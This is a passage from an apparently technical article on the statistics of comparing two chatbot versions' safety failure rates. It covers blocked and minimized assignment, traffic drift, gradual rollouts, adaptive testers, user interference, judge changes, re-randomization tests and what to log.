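Small blocks prevent most of this. With blocks of 4, the numbers of prompts the two versions receive in any cell between any two dates can differ by at most 4. ICH E9 recommends blocks partly for this reason. The *roadmap* simulated the azathioprine trial 10,000 times per assignment rule, with a similar trend in bilirubin. Under the truncated rule in the table, each person is assigned by a fair coin toss until one group is full, and everyone else then goes to the other group.

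| Assignment | False positives, ignoring bilirubin | Real effect detected, ignoring bilirubin | Real effect detected, adjusting for bilirubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple randomization | 4.8% | 61% | 97% |
| Blocks of 4 | 0.7% | 66% | 97% |
| Blocks of 2 | 0.6% | 65% | 97% |
| Truncated | 14.5% | 59% | 97% |

The truncated rule produces groups of equal size, but the last patients all end up in the same group. With blocked assignment, the unadjusted test is too cautious, as in the earlier examples without drift. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) found much the same. For a test with a nominal false positive rate of 2.5%, an extreme trend led to a rate of 0.7% with blocks and 3.3% with a plain random split within each period. Adjusting for bilirubin brought the false positive rate back to about 5% for every rule in the table. An evaluator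 who doesn't know what is drifting can adjust for the date instead, or get a p-value by re-running the assignment rule.

Minimization keeps the lead in each row small throughout the run. If B leads by 1 among Hindi prompts on Monday and by 2 on Friday, it received only one more of them than A in between. Each language and each harm category therefore stays nearly balanced in every week, even if the week is not a factor. (The proofs assume a stable mix of prompts, so it is worth checking the weekly counts.)

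Single cells have no such protection. Adding the week as a factor doesn't help, because minimization leaves interactions unbalanced. Suppose the failure rate of Hindi self-harm prompts rises from 2% to 22% in the second week, when 250 of them arrive. One version will typically get about 16 more of these than the other, which moves the raw difference by 0.3 points in an evaluation of 2,000 prompts. This is ordinary chance error, but blocks of 4 within cells would prevent most of it.

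For a fixed list of prompts, the evaluator can shuffle the list before the run. Shuffling is essential when the evaluator splits each cell as one long block, because such a block can put most of its A's first.

### Raising the new version's share partway

Operators often give a new version a small share of traffic and increase it if nothing goes wrong. *SQR* (2018) counted more than 300 different sequences of such increases at LinkedIn in 2015, with an average of four steps per experiment. If the traffic drifts at the same time, the date predicts both the version and prompt difficulty, so C2 fails as well as C1.

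Suppose B's share rises from 10% to 50% halfway through a run, just as the failure rate of the traffic doubles:

| Period | A's failures | B's failures | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 conversations | 180 of 9,000 (2.0%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | −0.2 |
| Second 10,000 conversations | 200 of 5,000 (4.0%) | 180 of 5,000 (3.6%) | −0.4 |
| Both together | 380 of 14,000 (2.7%) | 198 of 6,000 (3.3%) | +0.6 |

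B is safer in both periods but looks worse overall, because 83% of its conversations come from the harder period, compared with 36% of A's. The standard error of the raw difference is 0.27 points, so B would come out significantly worse on the ordinary test. If the two versions were equally safe, the test would still show a significant difference in about 93% of runs. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) reports that Microsoft's experimenters ran into it with gradual increases of this kind.

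Treating the period as a factor in the analysis restores C2, because every conversation within a period has the same chance of going to B. The failure rate can drift within a period without causing bias, as long as the split stays constant. Each period has half of the conversations, so the cell-weighted estimate is $0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.3$ points, with a standard error of 0.29 points using the actual counts. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate would be −0.35 points, because it gives more weight to the period with the more even split. If harm category and language are also factors, each combination of category, language and period becomes a cell.

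The mix of users can shift during a run even if the population stays the same. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulated two million visitors to a fantasy football site, each assigned to the current or the new design on their first visit. Frequent visitors tended to arrive early and responded better to the new design, while infrequent visitors responded better to the current one. With 10% of visitors assigned to the new design throughout, 3.90% of those on the current design and 3.71% of those on the new one bought a subscription. When the share assigned to the new design rose to 50% halfway through, the pooled rates were 3.62% and 3.95%, which made the worse design look better. Weighting the two periods equally gave 3.89% and 3.73%.

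An evaluator could also discard all data from before the last change in the split. According to Unofficial Google Data Science, this is valid if the final period is long enough to be representative, for example a full week when behaviour depends on the day. But it doesn't work in the fantasy football example, because most of the frequent visitors have already been assigned a design by then.

Some systems change the split after every unit, giving more traffic to whichever version has done better so far. Chandereng and Chappell (2019), in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*, simulated trials of 200 patients in which both treatments' success rates rose by 25 points. Under one such rule, this drift raised the false-positive rate from 7% to 14%, against a nominal 5%. When they kept the split constant within each of four blocks of 50 patients and compared the treatments within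 blocks, the rate was 8% with or without drift. With 100 blocks of two patients, many blocks contained only one treatment and so allowed no comparison, and the chance of detecting a 20-point difference fell from 83% to 32%. Periods with a constant split should therefore be long enough for both versions to receive plenty of units.

Minimization causes another problem when the split changes. *Sequence balance minimisation* points out that conventional minimization considers all allocations made so far. In the example above, A leads by 8,000 conversations when the target changes to 50%. A program that follows the score with probability 0.9 would then send about 90% of new conversations to B, instead of 50%, until B caught up after about 10,000 conversations. The two groups would then have equal totals, and every row of the table would look balanced. But B would have 10% of the early conversations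 and 90% of the late ones, so it would look 1.2 points worse despite being safer. The program therefore needs to start with an empty table each time the split changes.

Kuznetsova, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization in the age of platform trials*, stress that even when an unequal split stays constant, each unit should have the target chance of each treatment at every position in the sequence. Blocks meet this requirement, but minimization with an unequal target doesn't.

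The evaluator can detect these problems by plotting B's share and both versions' failure rates by day. If the failure rates move together while B's share stays flat, the drift does little harm to the comparison. If B's share moves too, the pooled comparison is suspect. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing experiment in which an algorithm sent most traffic to message A after the eighth day, although message B had the higher success rate on most days. Daily counts can also reveal a faulty assignment. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of a paper by Microsoft researchers, lists the ratio of users in the two groups among the basic checks of data quality. If 10,000 units are meant to be split equally, a split of 5,200 to 4,800 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 runs.

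Weighting by period gives the average difference over the periods in the run. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), reweighting can extend this result to another period if only the mix of users has changed, but not if the same users would now respond differently to the versions.

### Testers who react to earlier responses

Human testers and automated attackers usually see the response to one prompt before choosing the next. The difficulty of later prompts then depends on which version answered earlier ones, which violates C2.

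The comparison can go wrong even if the tester doesn't know the assignment rule and never tries to guess the next version. Suppose B's long explanations of its refusals give a tester ideas, so the tester follows every response from B with a hard prompt and every response from A with an easy one. The evaluator assigns the prompts in blocks of 4, all in one cell. Within a block, the next prompt has a two-thirds chance of going to the other version, because two of the three other entries belong to it. Between blocks, the chance is one half. On average, 62.5% of the hard prompts therefore go to A. If both versions fail on 22% of hard prompts and 2% of easy ones, A fails on 14.5% of its prompts and B on 9.5%, although the two are equally safe.

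The closest evidence from trials concerns investigators who guess the next treatment and choose a patient to suit it. The *roadmap* simulated this with 50 patients and no treatment effect, with the choice of a favourable or unfavourable patient moving the outcome by half a standard deviation. The false-positive rate was 38% to 40% with blocks of two, about 12.5% with Efron's biased coin at $p = 2/3$, and 5% with simple randomization. According to *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, randomly varying the block size doesn't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

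Simple randomization would also remove the 5-point gap in the example, because each coin toss is unrelated to anything the tester has seen. But what the tester learns from B would still help against A, so the evaluation would measure how A performs against someone who has practised on B. Users of A alone would not have that practice, so A may look less safe than it would be in real use.

Assigning each tester to one version for the whole evaluation solves both problems. The tester becomes the unit, and the outcome can be the tester's failure rate over a fixed number of prompts, or whether the tester found any failure within a fixed time. The number or time must be the same for both versions, because testers who stop after their first success would send fewer prompts to the weaker version. This design reduces the effective sample size. With 40 testers, 50 prompts each and a correlation of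 0.1 between a tester's verdicts, the 2,000 prompts give only about as much information as 340 independent ones.

Assigning whole sessions gives more units, but a human tester still remembers the previous session. A program can start each session with its memory erased, so sessions work well for automated attackers. The evaluator can also run the same program against both versions, as with ordinary prompts. If the goal is to compare responses to particular prompts rather than resistance to a persistent tester, the testers can write all the prompts in advance and the evaluator can shuffle them.

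The evaluator can check data already collected in two simple ways. The first is to have an older reference model answer all the prompts and see whether its failure rate depends on which version answered the previous prompt. In the example, that rate would be much higher after responses from B. The second is to compare the versions on each tester's first prompt only, since no earlier response could have influenced it. This comparison uses few prompts, so it can reveal only large problems.

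### Users who affect one another

The notation $Y_i(B)$ assumes that a unit's verdict depends only on the version it received. C1 relies on this assumption, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. It fails when one user's version affects another user's outcome, which is called *interference*. Users may swap prompts that worked, share an account, or work in a team whose stored memory contains text from both versions. Interference can also come through the service, for example if the operator tightens a shared filter after a series of failures by B.

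Suppose B's failures teach users which prompts work, and the users pass these prompts on. If everybody had A, 2% of conversations would fail, and if everybody had B, 6% would. A's failure rate rises by 0.2 points for every 10 points of traffic that B receives, because some of A's users try the shared prompts. B's rate rises in the same way, from 4% when hardly anyone has B:

| B's share of users | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Difference (points) |
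|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Complete switch from A to B | 2.0% before | 6.0% after | 4.0 |

The experiment shows only half the damage a full launch would do, however many users take part. A shared filter can also hide a difference between the versions, because if the operator tightens it because of B, A's failure rate may fall as well.

Online companies face this problem in markets. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) notes that an experimenter cannot just split advertisers into two groups, because advertisers from both groups compete in the same auctions. In a ride service, a dispatch rule for one group of passengers changes where the drivers are when the next passenger calls. In such systems, the bias of the plain difference can be as large as the effect itself, according to *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity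 via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (2025). It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots, since a safety failure doesn't use up a shared resource as a ride does.

The usual solution is to assign each group of people who affect one another, such as all accounts in a company, to a single version and to analyse the groups as families. The evaluator can also keep a separate memory for each version. This prevents interference through the software, but the evaluator cannot stop users from sharing prompts on a public forum.

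If users across the whole service can affect one another, the operator can switch everyone between versions over time. *ARMA-Design* (2024) describes experiments that divide the calendar into intervals and assign each interval to one version, either by a fresh coin toss or by alternating after a random start. The intervals are then the units, so four weeks of half-day intervals provide 56 units, even if they contain a million conversations. Effects can also carry over from one interval to the next. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) allows for carryover within a day but treats different days as independent. That may suit a ride service, where drivers go home at night, but shared prompts and stored memories persist overnight and can carry effects into the next day.

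Interference is hard to see in an ordinary split because both groups may look normal. Evaluators can detect it better by varying B's share across companies, for example by giving B to 10% of users in some randomly chosen companies and to 50% in others at the same time. Without interference within companies, A's failure rate should be the same in both sets. In the example above, it would be 2.2% in one set and 3.0% in the other. Comparing A's failure rate before and after an increase in B's share gives weaker evidence, because drift could produce the same pattern. Evaluators can also use logs to count how many of A's conversations drew on memory written by B.

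### A judge that changes midway

A change in the judge makes verdicts depend on the date, even if the versions and prompts stay the same. Like drift, this breaks C1. The judge changes when somebody edits its instructions or when the company that hosts it replaces the underlying model.

Changing a judge's instructions can greatly change the measured harmful rate. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six language models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses under twelve sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Some of the instructions differed in structure, but rewording alone changed DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1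 points. The study doesn't establish which wording is most accurate.

Two of the wordings show why it matters whether a change reaches both sides of a comparison:

| Wording for DeepSeek V3 | Wording for GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 13.3% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| Second | Second | 33.3% | 21.1% | 12.2 |
| First | Second | 13.3% | 21.1% | −7.8 |
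| Second | First | 33.3% | 8.3% | 25.0 |

DeepSeek V3 comes out as less safe under either wording when both models are judged with the same one, and part of the rewording's effect cancels in the difference. If the wording differs between the models, the entire effect enters the comparison and can reverse which model looks safer. Even using the same judge for both doesn't guarantee a stable result, since the difference more than doubles from the first row to the second. A stricter judge flags more answers from a model that gives many borderline ones. Two versions of one product may be more alike in how often they give borderline answers, but not if the developer changed how the new version handles borderline requests.

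An evaluator can accidentally apply different judges to the two versions, for instance by comparing B's new results with A's published ones. Gradually increasing B's share has a similar effect if the judge changes during the run, because the new judge then scores a larger fraction of B's responses than of A's. If a new judge, rather than harder traffic, had doubled the measured failure rate halfway through the run in the earlier example, the table would be the same and B would again appear worse.

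The best fix is to store all responses and have one unchanged judge reassess them in random order, without the version names. If that's impossible, perhaps because the operator had to delete the conversations, the evaluator can compare the versions separately before and after the change. The combined result averages over two definitions of failure, so it makes sense to report each period's result as well.

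The evaluator can detect a change in the judge by storing a few hundred responses from each version and having the judge reassess them every day. If the judge is otherwise consistent, 300 responses give a 95% chance of catching a change that affects one verdict in a hundred. The set should include borderline responses and all harm categories. In Zhang's data, the choice of instructions moved the harmful rate by 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment.

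## Testing by re-running the assignment rule

Drift, related prompts and a judge that changes midway all undermine the assumption that units are independent draws from one population. An evaluator can test for a difference between the versions without that assumption, because the assignment program supplies all the randomness that the test needs. The *re-randomization test* compares the observed difference with the differences that the same program would have produced from the same verdicts:

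1. Choose a statistic, such as B's failure rate minus A's, and calculate its observed value $t_{\text{obs}}$.
2. List the units in their original order, each with its factors as recorded at assignment and its verdict.
3. Run the assignment program on this list again with fresh random numbers, and recalculate the statistic as if each unit had received its newly drawn version.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say $R = 9{,}999$.
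5. Count the re-runs with a statistic at least as large as the observed one, and report

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : t_r \ge t_{\text{obs}}\}}{1 + R}$$

This is the one-sided p-value against B. A two-sided test compares absolute values.

Coart and colleagues carried out these steps for an eye-disease trial with 586 patients, re-running its minimization 10,000 times. They left out the two 1's in the formula, which allows a p-value of exactly zero. In *Fast Power Evaluation under Biased-Coin Minimization*, a test that re-ran the assignment of 2,000 units 4,999 times took between 1 and 1.6 seconds on one processor core.

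Regulators often prefer tests that re-run the assignment rule when a trial has used minimization. US guidance describes the appropriate methods as "generally randomization or permutation tests", according to *Adjusting confidence intervals under covariate-adaptive randomization in non-inferiority and equivalence trials* (2023). *Validity of tests for time-to-event endpoints* (2022) reports that some agencies have requested such tests because they distrusted the ordinary survival tests.

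### Eight prompts, worked in full

Suppose minimization with absolute differences and $p = 0.8$ has assigned eight prompts, using topic and language as factors:

| Order | Prompt | Chance of B | Version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-harm, Hindi | 50% | A | Safe |
| 2 | Other, English | 50% | B | Unsafe |
| 3 | Self-harm, English | 50% | B | Unsafe |
| 4 | Other, Hindi | 50% | A | Safe |
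| 5 | Self-harm, Hindi | 80% | B | Unsafe |
| 6 | Other, English | 20% | A | Safe |
| 7 | Self-harm, English | 20% | A | Safe |
| 8 | Other, Hindi | 80% | B | Unsafe |

At prompt 5, for example, the self-harm row is even and A leads by 2 in the Hindi row, so the program favours B.

B failed on all four of its prompts and A on none, a difference of 100 percentage points. No other assignment of these eight verdicts gives a difference that large, so a re-run matches it only if it assigns every prompt to the same version as before. Multiplying the probabilities of the eight original assignments gives the chance of this, $0.5^4 \times 0.8^4$, or 2.56%, which is the exact one-sided p-value. A simulation with 9,999 re-runs would produce about 256 matches and give roughly the same p-value.

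The p-value depends on the statistic. If the evaluator had chosen to count B's failures, every assignment that sends all four unsafe prompts to B would be as extreme as the actual one, wherever the safe prompts go. There are 16 such assignments, and their probabilities add up to a p-value of 4.72%. The evaluator therefore has to choose the statistic before seeing the verdicts.

The p-value also depends on the re-runs following the rule that made the assignment:

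| How the versions are redrawn | Possible assignments | p-value, difference in rates | p-value, B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimization, $p = 0.8$ | 256 | 2.56% | 4.72% |
| A coin toss for each prompt | 256 | 0.39% | 6.25% |
| Shuffling the eight versions | 70 | 1.43% | 1.43% |
| Shuffling within each cell | 16 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Minimization, $p = 1$ | 44 | 6.25% | 6.25% |

Only the first row is correct here. Shuffling is a *permutation test*, which treats every rearrangement as equally likely, but minimization makes some far more likely than others.

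When the rule always follows the score, as in the last row, only the tie-breaks are random, and they allow 44 of the 256 sequences. The actual sequence alone has a probability of 1/16, so no set of verdicts could have produced a p-value below 6.25%. More units usually mean more ties and therefore more possible sequences, but an assignment rule with no random element allows no test.

### Why the test needs no population

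Under the strong null, the verdicts would have been the same whichever assignment the program drew, and the actual assignment is one more draw from the program that produced the re-runs. With 9,999 re-runs there are 10,000 draws in total, and the actual one is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so it lands in the top 500 at most 5% of the time. The 1's in the formula are there because the actual assignment is one of the draws.

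This argument does not depend on where the prompts came from. They can be translations of one request, and they can get harder from week to week. The argument also holds with only eight units, but the conclusion covers only the units in the evaluation.

Simon and Simon, in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error* (2011), proved this for a wide class of assignment rules, including rules that react to earlier outcomes. Their proof writes the probability of the whole record as a chain, one unit after another, and needs one condition: given the labels and verdicts so far, the next unit must not depend on which versions the earlier units received. The chain then separates into

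$$P(\text{labels, verdicts, versions}) = P(\text{labels, verdicts}) \times \prod_i g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the chance with which the program gave unit $i$ its version. The first factor can contain any drift and any dependence between prompts. The second is exactly what a re-run draws from.

The proof also covers randomness in a language model's output. Two versions could receive different verdicts on a prompt just because each samples its response, so the strong null, taken literally, would be false even for identical versions. Simon and Simon require only that each unit's verdict has the same probability distribution under both versions, so the test stays exact if every prompt has the same failure probability with A as with B.

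They simulated trials of 50 patients in which outcomes improved steadily over time and the rule favoured whichever treatment was ahead. An ordinary rank test at the 5% level gave 20.5% false positives, and the re-randomization test gave 5.0%. However, its chance of detecting a real effect in trials without drift was 76%, against 90% with an equal split throughout. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) likewise notes that such tests protect against unknown time trends but can lose power, especially when the assignment probabilities vary a lot.

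After minimization with an equal split, re-randomization tests seem to lose little power. *Comparison between asymptotic and re-randomisation tests under non-proportional hazards* simulated survival trials and found almost the same power for both kinds of test. With 50 patients, some of the adjusted large-sample tests gave too many false positives, while the re-randomization tests kept the false-positive rate at the nominal level. The ordinary test is too conservative after balancing, but the re-randomization test avoids this problem because its re-runs are as well balanced as the actual assignment.

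The test can also handle a changing split. In the gradual launch described earlier, B looked 0.6 points worse although it was safer in both periods. If the re-runs change the split at the same point in the sequence, their differences centre on about +0.9 points, because B gets most of its conversations from the harder period in every re-run. The observed +0.6 is about one standard deviation below that. The re-randomization test gives no evidence against B, whereas the ordinary test showed a significant deterioration.

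The re-runs have to copy the real procedure in other respects too. If the program assigned whole users, each re-run must assign whole users.

### From no effect at all to no average difference

A small p-value is evidence that the version matters for some units. It does not by itself rule out the weak null, an average difference of zero. When only the weak null holds, the observed difference can vary more from one evaluation to the next than it does across the re-runs.

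The mismatch is easiest to see without cells. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the variances of a single outcome under each version and $\pi$ be B's share. The true variance of the difference is

$$\frac{v_A}{(1-\pi)\,n} + \frac{v_B}{\pi\, n}$$

The re-runs mix the outcomes of both versions, and when the average difference is zero their variance is approximately

$$\frac{v_A}{\pi\, n} + \frac{v_B}{(1-\pi)\,n}$$

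Each version's variance is divided by the other version's sample size. The two expressions agree only when the split is equal or $v_A = v_B$. Two versions with the same overall failure rate have the same overall variance, since $v = p(1-p)$, but their variances within cells can still differ.

The usual fix is to divide the difference by its standard error, both in the actual data and in every re-run. If the standard error is correct in both places, both ratios approach the same normal curve in large samples. Bugni and colleagues proved that this works for permutation tests that shuffle the versions within each cell, when the versions were assigned using blocks or a biased coin. The ordinary standard error is good enough with an equal split, but with an unequal split the test needs one that takes account of the cells. In one of their simulations, block assignment put 70% of 200 units in one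 treatment group. The permutation test had a false-positive rate of 10.3% with the ordinary standard error and 5.0% with the corrected one. The outcomes were continuous, and the treatment effect varied with the characteristic that defined the cells.

These theorems do not cover minimization. *Fast Power Evaluation under Biased-Coin Minimization* gives the closest result, for an equal split. When the difference between the versions varies by cell, the re-runs can have a slightly wrong spread, because the actual assignment and the re-runs depend on the same sequence of labels and so resemble each other. The formula for this error relies on assumptions about how minimization behaves over long runs. The article states these assumptions but does not prove them for the absolute-difference score. Dividing by the usual standard error would probably not remove the error, since that standard error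 is calculated as if the actual assignment and the re-run were unrelated.

In practice the error is small. In simulations with plausible differences between cells, the variance of the re-runs was at most 4% too large. In patterns constructed to maximize the error, the variance was about 11% too large for yes-or-no outcomes and 19% too large for continuous ones. By the article's formula, an excess of 19% lowers the false-positive rate of a 5% test to about 3.3%. The error is even smaller when failures are rare. In the earlier example with three harm categories, the variation in the difference between cells made up about 0.1% of the total variance, so doubling it would raise the total by only about 0.1%.

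### Margins and intervals

An evaluator may need to show that B is at most one percentage point worse, or to report an interval for the difference. For continuous measurements, the standard method assumes that B adds the same amount $\tau$ to every unit's outcome. The evaluator subtracts each candidate $\tau$ from B's outcomes and runs the test, and the interval contains every $\tau$ that the test does not reject.

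This assumption makes no sense for verdicts, because no version can add 0.01 to an outcome that is either 0 or 1. *Validity of tests for time-to-event endpoints* lists tests against a margin among the cases where the re-randomization test "is not clearly defined".

The evaluator can still do the subtraction and treat the result as an approximation. With a margin of 10 points, a failure by B would count as 0.9 and a safe response by B as −0.1. The test is then no longer exact, because the version each unit received can be inferred from the adjusted numbers. In simulations of this method after minimization, *Fast Power Evaluation under Biased-Coin Minimization* found false-positive rates of 2.3% to 2.5% at a nominal 2.5%. However, about half or more of the simulated units had the event, so these results are weak evidence about failure rates of 1%. It is simpler to report the re-randomization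 p-value with the interval from the cell-weighted estimator, and to state that the interval needs the stronger assumptions.

### Unequal splits

With an equal split, the re-run differences centre on zero because of the same symmetry that keeps the average imbalance in each cell at zero. *Minimize the use of minimization with unequal allocation* (Proschan, Brittain and Kammerman, 2011) showed that this does not hold for unequal splits. At the time, defenders of minimization argued that the re-randomization test was available but hardly necessary, since it agreed with ordinary tests except in very small trials.

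*Sequence balance minimisation* retells their simplest example. B's target share is two thirds, there is one factor, and the program always follows the score. In each group of three prompts at the same level, the only possible orders are BAB, with probability 2/3, and ABB, with probability 1/3, so the third prompt always goes to B.

The re-runs centre on the average over the two orders, which is half the gap between the failure rates of the third and second prompts. Suppose 100 such groups contain 6 failures among the third prompts and 2 among the second. The re-runs then centre on +2 points, even if the versions are equally safe.

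The test remains valid under the strong null, because the actual assignment has the same skew as the re-runs, but it loses power. If B is worse, the third prompts fail more often because B handled all of them, and this moves the centre of the re-runs towards the observed difference. On average the centre moves by a third of the true difference, which leaves two thirds for the test to detect. For small differences, the loss of power is the same as from discarding a third of the prompts. If a two-sided test would detect a difference 80% of the time after permuted blocks, it would detect the same difference about 63% of the time under this rule.

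Fang and Ma compare this displacement with the shift problem because both come from the lack of symmetry. Permuted blocks avoid both problems. *Sequence balance minimisation* proposes another rule that uses only the current block within each factor level. This rule's re-run distributions were centred on zero in all simulated scenarios, which had 30 to 120 units.

### Testers who choose the next prompt

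Simon and Simon's condition fails when testers see one response before writing the next prompt. The test is then valid only if the tester would have written the same later prompts whichever version had responded, which is a much stronger claim than that the two versions have equal failure rates.

Simon and Simon tried a mild violation, in which each patient's outlook improved as the current chance of receiving the new treatment rose. The false-positive rate was 6.4% instead of 5%, a bias they considered small. The bias can be far larger, as in the earlier example of a tester who got ideas from B's refusals, where A's failure rate came out 5 points higher although the versions were equally safe. The re-runs would treat the prompts as fixed, so the differences they produce would centre on zero, and with 2,000 prompts the test would report a significant difference in about nine out of ten evaluations.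 Assigning each tester to one version, and re-running the assignment of testers, restores the guarantee.

### What to log

The evaluator can re-run an assignment only from a complete record of it:

- the order in which the program assigned the units, including any that later dropped out
- each unit's factors as the program saw them, even if somebody has since corrected a label
- the software version and all settings, such as the score, the weights, $p$, the rule for ties and the position of any change in the split
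- the random seed

The order matters because the same prompts in a different order have different chances of going to B. Using corrected labels in the re-runs causes a similar problem, because the re-runs would balance rows that the program never received.

Reproducing the actual assignments before the analysis, as recommended earlier, requires the original seed. A mismatch points to a wrong setting, a changed random-number library or an assignment made by hand. The re-runs use new random numbers, so the test is still possible if the seed is lost, but nobody can then confirm that the re-runs follow the real rule.

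The record should also include units without a verdict. If B times out more often and the evaluator drops those prompts, the remaining list depends on the assignment, and the re-runs no longer show what would have happened under other assignments. A rule fixed in advance, such as counting a timeout as safe, keeps every assigned unit in the test. The record should also include the planned number of units, because Simon and Simon's proof assumes that the evaluator fixed it beforehand. Their extension covers interim looks at sizes chosen in advance, but not stopping as soon as the difference looks significant.
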